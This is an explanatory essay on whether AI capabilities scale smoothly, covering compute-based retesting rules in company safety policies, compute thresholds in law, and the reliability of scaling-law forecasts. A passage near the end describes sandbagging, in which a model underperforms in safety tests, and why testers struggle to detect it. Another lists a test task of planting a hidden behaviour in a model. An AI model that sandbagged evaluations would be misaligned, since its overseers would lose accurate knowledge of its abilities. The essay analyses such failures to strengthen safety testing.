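# Smooth capability scaling as an assumption in AI safety evaluations, and the risk of unexpected jumps

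## Training compute, capability tests and the meanings of "smooth"

Smooth capability scaling is the assumption that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models grow gradually and predictably as developers put more computation, data and research into building them. Much of the safety testing at AI companies relies on this assumption. Companies cannot test a model for dangerous abilities continuously during development, so they test at intervals, which some have set by the amount of computation used in training. If abilities grow gradually, a model that is very bad at planning a cyberattack today will be at most mediocre at it by the next test, and the company will have time to prepare safeguards. But if a strong ability can emerge within one interval, the company may train, and perhaps release, a dangerous model while relying on test results from a harmless predecessor.

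### Basic terms

Most of the models in question are large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is usually estimated as six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model with 67 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

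*Pretraining loss* is the model's average error at this prediction. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If a better model gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69. Average loss falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute grows, and researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. However, a safety tester cannot tell from the loss whether a model can write a working computer virus.

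Testers measure a model's capabilities by setting it tasks. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 mathematics problems that are hard for people, and a model that solves 150 of them scores 50%. A *dangerous-capability test* uses tasks that stand in for a harmful act. For example, a tester might give the model a simulated company network and ask it to steal a particular file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes how developers typically use a low score on such tests to argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm and therefore needs no special safeguards.

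The argument requires a *capability threshold*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each one as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to bring about severe harm along a foreseeable path. One of them concerns manipulation and covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google also defines alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning if a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The scheme works as long as no model goes from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between two assessments. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" looks inadequate, Google may test more often or adjust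 the alert threshold.

### Four claims behind one word

When people call AI progress smooth, they may mean that capability is a continuous function of training compute, that it is predictable, that it changes in small steps from one model to the next, or that it changes slowly over calendar time. These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument for one is often weak support for the others.

Continuity in the mathematical sense promises a tester very little. It means that a small enough increase in compute produces as small an increase in capability as one likes, and it leaves open how small is small enough. Take an invented model family whose success rate p on a set of hacking tasks follows an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 25.5))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The curve has no break anywhere. What the developer sees depends on how far apart its models are,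 starting in each case from a model of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Growth in compute from one model to the next | Tasks solved by successive models |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.7%, 4%, 19%, 57%, 89%, 98% |
| 4 times | 0.7%, 74%, 99.9% |
| 10 times | 0.7%, 99.3% |

A developer who multiplies compute by ten crosses the whole curve in one scale-up. Even the most cautious developer in the table sees one rise of 38 percentage points. The size of the steps therefore depends partly on AI itself and partly on how much companies increase compute at a time.

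Predictability is separate from both continuity and step size. Suppose a second family follows a curve of the same shape with its midpoint at 10^27.5 FLOP, a hundred times further along. A developer whose largest model used 10^24.5 FLOP would expect to see no solved tasks out of a thousand in either family. The developer could not tell from its data which curve it was on, although both are continuous. If it knew the curve, it could predict even the enormous tenfold leap in the table. Discontinuous jumps can also be predictable. If a developer decides that only models above a certain size will have a memory long enough to hold an entire codebase, tasks that need the whole codebase become possible at exactly that size, and the developer knows this beforehand because it made the rule. Small steps, meanwhile, can be unpredictable. Each new model might gain anywhere from nothing to five points,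 with no pattern, so that no single release would shock anyone but nobody could predict the tenth model's score.

How fast capability grows over calendar time also depends on how fast its inputs grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to verify agreements to restrain AI, models the pace of capability growth as research productivity multiplied by the square root of the compute devoted to research. Installed compute doubles every six months, and research productivity rises with the capability of the current AI. On the same compute, research by AI that surpasses human scientists in every field goes ten times as fast as research at an earlier milestone, which the paper calls the Automated Coder. The equations contain no jumps, yet capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about 3 months to cover the second. The numbers are assumptions,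 not forecasts, but the model shows that capability can be a smooth function of its inputs and still grow too fast for a safety team that works at human speed. Growth that is slow on average can also include large jumps. A company that releases one model every five years, each vastly better than the last, has a modest average pace but gives its testers no intermediate model to learn from.

### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

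Shah and colleagues state one version of the assumption, which they call *approximate continuity*. They assume that as developers gain computing power and data and put more R&D effort into AI, its general capabilities will improve in a fairly smooth and predictable way, with no large, abrupt jumps relative to those inputs. They state that they make no assumption about the rate of progress in calendar time.

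In the terms above, this definition combines predictability with small steps. A footnote counts a drastic enough acceleration relative to the inputs as a jump, because it would have the same implications, so the assumption is not really about mathematical continuity despite its name. If the steep S-curve described general capability, it would violate the assumption for a developer who scaled tenfold at a time. An individual skill can still arrive abruptly, because the definition covers only general capability.

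The paper relies heavily on this assumption. It lets Shah and colleagues plan for the abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several scale-ups, and put off preparing for AI of arbitrary power. It also lets them test their safety methods on today's models and expect to catch a mistaken belief while the stakes are still tolerable. They regard the evidence for it, which ranges from historical base rates to studies of benchmark scores, as relatively robust. They treat predictability as a matter of degree. Developers need wider safety margins when gains are less predictable, and if gains were entirely unpredictable, adequate protection would be impractical.

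The assumption is compatible with very rapid change because it includes R&D effort among the inputs. If AI systems come to do expert-level machine learning research, Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large discontinuous jump with respect to time. They hold that approximate continuity would survive it, since the cause would be a surge in research effort, now supplied by machines. This is consistent, but research effort is much harder to measure than training compute, especially when machines supply it, and almost any sudden gain can be attributed afterward to research that was more effective than expected. A test schedule based on compute alone would miss the surge altogether. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, installed compute grows by a factor of only about 1.4 during the three months in which capability rises through the second half of its scale.

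In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan (2025) pressed Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, on how this would work in practice. The approach depends on running experiments, thinking about the results and building remedies, and these take days or months when people do them, however smooth the curve is when plotted against research effort. Albanie replied that the developer would keep measuring its models' R&D ability and projecting its safety buffers forward, with checks coming closer together in calendar time. If a remedy could not be ready before the next stage, development would have to stop. Filan then asked whether AI systems would have to do much of the safety work if milestones arrived every three days, and soon every day and a half. Albanie agreed that they would in a fast-moving period.

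So the plan can handle rapid progress only if AI systems can also do trustworthy safety research by then, and if the company actually stops when they can't. Neither condition follows from approximate continuity. The second depends on how a company would behave under competition, which scaling curves don't measure.

### When a surprise is tolerable

Shah and colleagues accept some sudden, unforeseen improvements, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A hypothetical cyber capability shows how much protection each condition gives. Suppose an attack on a company has five stages: finding a way in, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), spreading to other machines, locating the valuable data, and getting it out unnoticed. Suppose also that the stages succeed or fail independently, so the chance of a complete attack is the product of the five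 success rates.

According to the paper, a jump is too large if the model goes in one step from complete inability to reliable performance. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 2% success rate. If a new model raises each rate to 40%, the complete attack still succeeds only about 1% of the time, compared with 77% if it raises each to 95%. This supports the paper's reasoning that the severe harms it considers depend on complex plans and therefore on reliability. But at the 1% rate, an attacker who can easily make a hundred independent attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success. A moderate jump may therefore matter for cyberattacks, where failure often does the attacker little harm. The paper's condition fits better where a failed attempt exposes the attacker or uses up something scarce.

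Surprises are too frequent when a developer can no longer deal with them with reasonable effort. Suppose the cyber jump requires two months of urgent work, in which engineers restrict access to the model and build monitoring for the new kind of attack. One such episode every two years would be a nuisance, one every three months would take up most of the team's time, and one every month would leave the team permanently behind. Calendar time therefore matters here, although the definition of approximate continuity leaves it out. If compute grows faster, the same number of surprises per tenfold increase becomes a heavier load unless the response also speeds up. A low frequency also doesn't limit the damage from a surprise that does occur.

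The condition on generality requires a sudden gain to stay within a narrow skill, because other skills will then probably hold back the real-world task. Suppose that only exploit-writing jumps, from 2% to 95%, while the other four stages of the attack stay at 30%. The complete attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and the bottleneck argument holds. But if the other four stages had already risen to 95% over several earlier models, the same jump would raise the success rate of the complete attack from 1.6% to 77%. A narrow jump is therefore safe only while the model lacks something else the task requires, and a human accomplice may be able to supply it. To apply the condition, a tester has to know how well the model does on each component of the dangerous task, because its score on the complete task would stay near zero until the last bottleneck was removed.

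### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that we can say how big a jump is. Measured in percentage points, the rise from 2% to 40% in the example is smaller than a rise from 40% to 95% (38 points against 55). Another common measure of success rates is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the first rise is slightly larger (3.5 units against 3.3). Both calculations are correct, so which model counts as the breakthrough depends on the scale used.

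The trouble is worse with benchmarks, because someone chose the tasks. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, uses FrontierMath as an example. A model that suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems gains 20 percentage points. A new way of training may have made it much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been alike and all required one skill it had lacked. The score is the same either way, so the only way to tell is to look at which problems it newly solved. Scores jump when models reach a difficulty shared by many of the tasks and plateau where there is a gap in difficulty, even if the pace of real progress doesn't change.

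One response is to combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models that have taken several benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into its expected score on each one. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have values of 130 and 150. A score on a single benchmark can mislead. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives a version of the model GPT-5 mini an index value of 141.96, with scores of 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad and 19% on FrontierMath. A gain in capability may greatly raise a model's score on one test but barely change it on another that is too hard or too easy.

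Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the index itself is linear, because its spacing comes from the assumed shape of the S-curves, and a different shape could fit the data as well and space the models differently. The data are much stronger evidence of which of two models is better than of how much better it is. This point about measurement seems right, but it does not make the index useless, since Lewis grants that a different curve would mostly change the fine detail and not the broad picture.

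Even when capability is measured in units of time, whether progress looks smooth depends on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the entire gain in AI's history up to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between a one-minute horizon and 293 minutes. Epoch AI found that, when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A steady line on the index is therefore an exponential curve in minutes, and readers of the two charts could disagree about whether anything sudden had happened.

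Rescaling the vertical axis affects the four meanings of "smooth" differently. A continuous curve stays continuous as long as the rescaling is itself continuous. The size of a step, however, depends entirely on the scale, and so does any claim that a gain was larger than the previous trend implied. Order is affected least. Whether a model has gone from below an alert threshold to above a critical level between two tests depends only on order, so the answer is the same on every scale that ranks the models the same way. But how wide the gap between those two levels should be is a question about size. To answer it, a developer needs a unit with a known connection to harm, such as the success rate of the complete attack, and a general index does not provide one.

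## Evaluation rules tied to compute and the premises behind them

A company that wants a gap between its alarm and the level of real danger needs a unit to measure the gap in, and the first AI safety policies used compute. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set out such a rule in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company named a multiple of *effective compute* after which it would test its models again:

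| Policy | Retest when effective compute grows by | Other occasions for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough, and as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (stated as an aim) | 6 times | Every 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |

Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more hardware. If a company triples its training compute and also adopts a method that gets the same result from half as much, the new model has six times the effective compute of the old one. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning (the further training that shapes a model after pretraining). It proposed tracking this through a measure of capability, such as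 loss on a test set. One way is to fit a curve of loss against compute for the old method, then use it to find how much compute that method would have needed to reach the new model's loss. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

### How Anthropic's first rule worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to put protections against theft in place before training such a model, because a thief could misuse even an unreleased model. It therefore had to recognize that level 3 was near while its models were still below it.

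This is hard to do because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious testing takes a long time, so a company that means to stop short of a level may overshoot it. Anthropic's answer was to test often and set a warning threshold about a factor of six in effective compute below level 3. A model just below the threshold at one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of level 3, so training could continue during testing. For more dangerous levels, Anthropic suggested that it might test at every doubling or keep a wider margin.

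To apply the sixfold margin, a developer has to convert it into a test score. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a competent expert two to eight hours, such as breaking into a badly secured server or adding a hidden behaviour to a small language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that people could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks triggered the alarm, a threshold Anthropic chose to be conservative so that it would provide the margin. But a model that passes half the tasks could be two, six or twenty times short of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. To tell which, a developer has to know how success on the tasks rises with effective compute, including for models larger than any it has.

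If a model triggered the warning test before the level 3 protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. It might conclude that the test was too cautious, and would then write new tests and resume training. If the model had already passed level 3, the company would lock down access to the weights (the model's parameters), consider deleting them, and revise the policy to prevent the same failure from recurring. These last steps would begin only after someone discovered the problem.

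Forecasts had little formal weight in this scheme. Anthropic would predict each model's capabilities before training it, but only to inform its executives and board. OpenAI gave forecasts more weight. If it expected a model to reach its "high" risk level, it would strengthen its security by then, and if it expected "critical" risk, it would have to put sufficient safeguards in place before development reached that level. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and now project that a model still in training will reach critical cyber risk within six months. The company stops work on the model until the safeguards exist. Such a rule depends heavily on the projection, but it can take effect well before any test score crosses a threshold.

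### Why the companies gave up their intervals

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval, extended the three-month schedule to six months, and dropped the sixfold margin. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The science of evaluation was also too immature to say confidently how wide the margin should be, so Anthropic would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would change its test results.

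The company had also not fully followed its first policy. Its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists the lapses it found when it reviewed the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered this a minimal risk for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

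This reasoning is somewhat circular. One purpose of a margin is to protect the company if a capability rises faster than expected between tests, and Anthropic excused not having one on the grounds that it expected capabilities to rise smoothly. It may well have been right about the models of 2024. But the log contains no measurements supporting this, and a developer that cannot establish its margin has little basis for judging how smooth its progress is.

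Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, contains the last form of the compute rule. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was required, although the official in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment. That official could also limit the next scale-up to less than fourfold when a model was just below a capability threshold.

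The definition of effective compute had changed by then. A K-fold increase now meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no metric for improvements after pretraining, so it used a six-month period instead.

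Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this schedule and has no compute interval. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it publishes one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically, and it mentions multiples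 of effective compute only in a footnote that illustrates the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

The schedule only covers when Anthropic publishes reports, and the company may test its models much more often than that. The change also helps outsiders, who can check a publication date but could not check a figure for effective compute that the company measured itself. They cannot check whether Anthropic was right to decide that a new model was not significantly more capable.

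Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, none of which directly concerns compute intervals. It had found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels.

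Anthropic did not say why it dropped the fourfold interval. The most likely explanation is that an interval only sets when a company checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is of limited use when the results are repeatedly inconclusive. The company had also been unable to determine the size of its margin since 2024, which removed most of the justification for choosing fourfold.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits advances in reasoning with unlocking new capabilities without as much training as before. This let OpenAI release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks. It now measures the capabilities it tracks at each deployment the framework covers, and also tests during development. A rule that requires new tests only when compute doubles suits a company whose progress comes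 mainly from larger training runs, and OpenAI no longer described its progress that way.

Anthropic has dropped its interval, while OpenAI's later framework centres on deployments and Google's 2026 framework on the alert thresholds described earlier. All three companies now leave more to judgment than they did in 2023 and 2024, when each had to run a test once a set number was reached, whether or not anyone at the company thought it necessary.

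### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use a fixed compute threshold to decide which models bring legal duties for their developers, whereas the companies used compute intervals to decide when to test again. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

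California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's figure includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. Anthropic lists both laws and the EU's codes of practice among the measures that have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

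Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. A successor trained with ten times the compute is above both, as is every larger model after it. Fixed thresholds therefore cannot determine when to test again, and the testing schedule needs another basis. These laws also count raw operations without adjusting for better algorithms, so a developer with better algorithms can build a more capable model without using more compute.

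The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act, covers repeated testing. Signatories define *trigger points* at which they will run lighter evaluations between full assessments. They may base these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the compute a model uses when it runs), or the tools and permissions the model has. Under the Code, a company could choose to test each time compute increases fourfold, or every month instead.

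Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that work less well than hoped.

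The Code does not specify the size of the margin or the length of the interval. This avoids the problem Anthropic had in 2024, when it was committed to a sixfold margin that it could not measure. It also means a regulator who thinks a company's margin is too thin has no figure in the Code to compare it with.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for compute intervals is that a developer who follows the rule will learn that a dangerous ability is near, and will have safeguards ready, before any of its models can do serious harm. None of the policies lays the argument out in steps, but it needs something like the following premises:

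1. The compute measure captures whatever changes a model's capability.
2. Performance on dangerous tasks follows that measure predictably.
3. No dangerous ability goes from absent to reliable within one interval.
4. Tests reveal the ability a model has.
5. If a surprise happens anyway, the developer notices in time to act.

If the compute measure leaves out a source of improvement, a model can improve without becoming due for a test. Suppose a developer takes a model it has already tested, connects it to a computer terminal, gives it a place to keep notes, and lets it try each task a hundred times. The model may now complete attacks that it failed before, though its training compute is the same. The companies knew about this gap, and Anthropic added its three-month rule to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. But a calendar rule depends on a separate premise, that a model cannot gain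 too much ability in three months, or in six. This is a claim about the speed of progress, and approximate continuity does not support it.

The 2025 definition of effective compute makes this premise almost true by definition, since any gain on the relevant tasks counts as a gain in effective compute. But the developer then has to test a model to find out whether it is due for further testing. This is workable because the developer can use quick automated tests to decide when to run slow and expensive ones. The rule then depends on scores on the quick tests rising along with the dangerous ability. If the quick tests cover coding and science but the model gets better at deceiving people, the developer may see no reason to test further.

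If performance follows compute only loosely, the developer cannot tell from a single score how wide its margin is. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks, when a model that solved 60% would be dangerous. If each doubling of compute adds ten percentage points, reaching 60% takes 16 times as much compute, and a sixfold margin is ample. If the next doubling will add 40 points, reaching 60% takes only twice as much compute, and the developer does not have a sixfold margin.

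An alarm can also go off much too early and stop useful work. Anthropic's first policy provided for this by letting the company write new tests after a false alarm. But to decide that an alarm was false, the company would need to know how far the model was from danger, and a loose relationship hides that distance. Commercial pressure will also make a developer more inclined to judge an alarm false.

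Jumps are a separate concern because a developer can predict capability well on average and still be badly wrong about one ability. If that ability emerges within a single interval between tests, the tests provide no warning. Unpredictable progress does not undermine the test schedule as long as each gain is small. The third premise therefore matters most for getting any warning, while predictability matters for knowing how much warning a given margin provides.

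Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would have locked down the weights after a jump past level 3. By then it would already have broken its promise to have protections in place before training such a model, and a thief might have had weeks to steal it. Testing at every doubling of compute would catch some rises that testing at every fourfold increase misses. It could not prevent a jump that takes less than a doubling, but the developer would find out sooner.

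These rules assume that the test scores are accurate. Even if a company tests on schedule and capability rises smoothly, every result could be too low. Anthropic warned that training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide an ability the model still has. Tests in the middle of a training run can also understate a model's abilities, because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that would make them usable.

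Anthropic admitted leaving some techniques out of some tests, including chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. Best-of-N can make a large difference, since a model that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Anthropic considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low.

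Weak testing can also create the appearance of a jump. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test, and six months later a better prompting technique gets 50% from the same model. Only the measurement changed, but anyone relying on the first result was unprotected all along. If testing always fell short by the same amount, the developer could widen its safety margin to allow for it, but a shortfall that varies from model to model is harder to correct.

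OpenAI tracks the most troubling form of this problem, *sandbagging*, in which a model performs very differently in a safety test than it would under real conditions. The company plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true result. Testers can do either only if they already suspect that a model is sandbagging.

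The last premise matters most if the others fail. A developer that cannot rule out jumps may still avoid harm if it keeps each new model secure and tests it before anyone uses it. If the developer notices a jump too late, employees or customers may already be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. Noticing the jump is not enough, because safeguards such as better security take time to build. OpenAI gave this as its reason for forecasting risks.

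The time a company has to evaluate a model depends on how fast its models improve. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic aimed to assess a model and decide what to do within about a month of it becoming "notably more capable". That was reasonable when new generations of models arrived many months apart. But OpenAI describes a critical level of self-improvement at which AI produces a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, each month-long assessment would end at about the time the model it covered became obsolete.

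## How well compute predicts performance on tasks

A developer can tell how wide its compute margin is only if it can predict how well a larger model would do on its tests. Researchers have worked on such predictions for years, mostly to save money, because a series of small experiments costs far less than one disappointing large model. OpenAI also had safety in mind. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company called predictable scaling a large focus of the project and argued that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety and deployment.

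### The two-step forecast

Forecasters commonly work in two steps. They first predict a model's pretraining loss from its training compute, using a scaling law of the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the compute. They estimate the constants E, A and α by training small models and measuring their losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other term is the part of the loss that more training can remove. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of it.

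They then predict the score on a task from the loss, often with an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the model solves half the tasks, and k sets how steep the curve is. Forecasters also fit a floor and a ceiling, since a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%.

In an invented example, E is 1.7, the removable part of the loss is 0.8 at 10²² FLOP, α is 0.1, k is 50 and L₀ is 2.205:

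| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.500 | 0.0% |
| 10²³ | 2.335 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.205 | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.101 | 99.5% |

The loss falls by a little less with each step, in a pattern that is easy to extrapolate by eye. The score, however, rises from near zero to near its maximum in two steps.

A small error in the predicted loss can therefore cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 2.205 for the model at 10²⁴ FLOP, and so a score of 50%. The model would score 27% if the true loss were 0.02 higher and 73% if it were 0.02 lower, although either error is less than 1% of the loss. The same error at 10²³ FLOP would hardly matter, since the score would stay below 0.5%. With a gentler curve (k = 10), the 50% forecast would be off by only five percentage points in either direction.

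In this example, a difference of 0.02 in loss corresponds to about a 1.5-fold change in compute, so a sixfold margin would easily cover the mistake. But the developer can only know this if it knows L₀ and k, and it can learn very little about either from models that all score near zero, no matter how well it predicts the loss.

Researchers can predict loss quite accurately. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7%, using runs that together took a three-hundredth of that model's training compute. At a loss of 2.5, that error would be about 0.018, close to the error in the example. So even a very good loss forecast can leave the score very uncertain where the S-curve is steep.

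The small models also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. With 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. Laws fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed closely over the sizes trained, but their forecasts diverged farther from those sizes, and they gave very different values of E.

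One such disagreement is between the law in the table and a rival in which E is 1.5, the removable part is 1.0 at 10²² FLOP, and α is 0.08. Between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, the two differ by at most 0.005, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. At 10²⁴ FLOP they differ by 0.013, and the forecast score is 50% under one and 66% under the other.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues also predicted how often their models would answer wrongly on standard tests. For this step they replaced the S-curve with an exponential, Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL), in which the error rate falls faster as the loss declines. Using a twentieth of the compute of their largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted its average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Their forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The table gives the size of each mistake as a share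 of the true error rate, for models of this size trained on three different collections of text:

| Test | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.1% | 0.05% | 3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 80% | 26% | 82% |

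If a model actually gets 30% of questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was either 54% or 6%. A forecast that far off would be of little use for planning a safety test.

Averaging helps because forecast errors on different tasks partly cancel, but it can also hide a jump on a single task, which is what a safety tester is looking for. If the score on one of the 17 tasks rose by 60 points and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 3.5 points. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate while missing a large change on one task.

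The conditions also favoured accurate prediction. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a model with only 154 million parameters beat chance on them by at least ten percentage points. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it leaves out tasks on which small models show no ability. The second step needed larger models than the first. When the researchers left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of that fit, the prediction error for the RedPajama average grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. The model whose performance they predicted used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk.

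Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the same data for all 46 tasks. They judged that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after the loss was transformed. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Lourie and his co-authors classified the shapes of the trends and did not measure forecast errors, so the 39% figure does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) go further than the figure supports when they cite it, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, as evidence that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. A task that follows a clean S-curve counts against predictability in Lourie's scheme, although a forecaster with data from the middle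 of the curve might predict it well. Some of the tasks without a trend may also have been too hard for models this small. The figure is still a good reason not to assume that a law exists.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that the trend differed between the groups on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one group's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. The first group had offered fewer answer choices, and the groups also differed in model design and in how they presented the tasks. This finding may matter more to safety testers than the other one, because it means a company cannot safely rely on another laboratory's scaling law and may have to recheck its own after changing a test's format.

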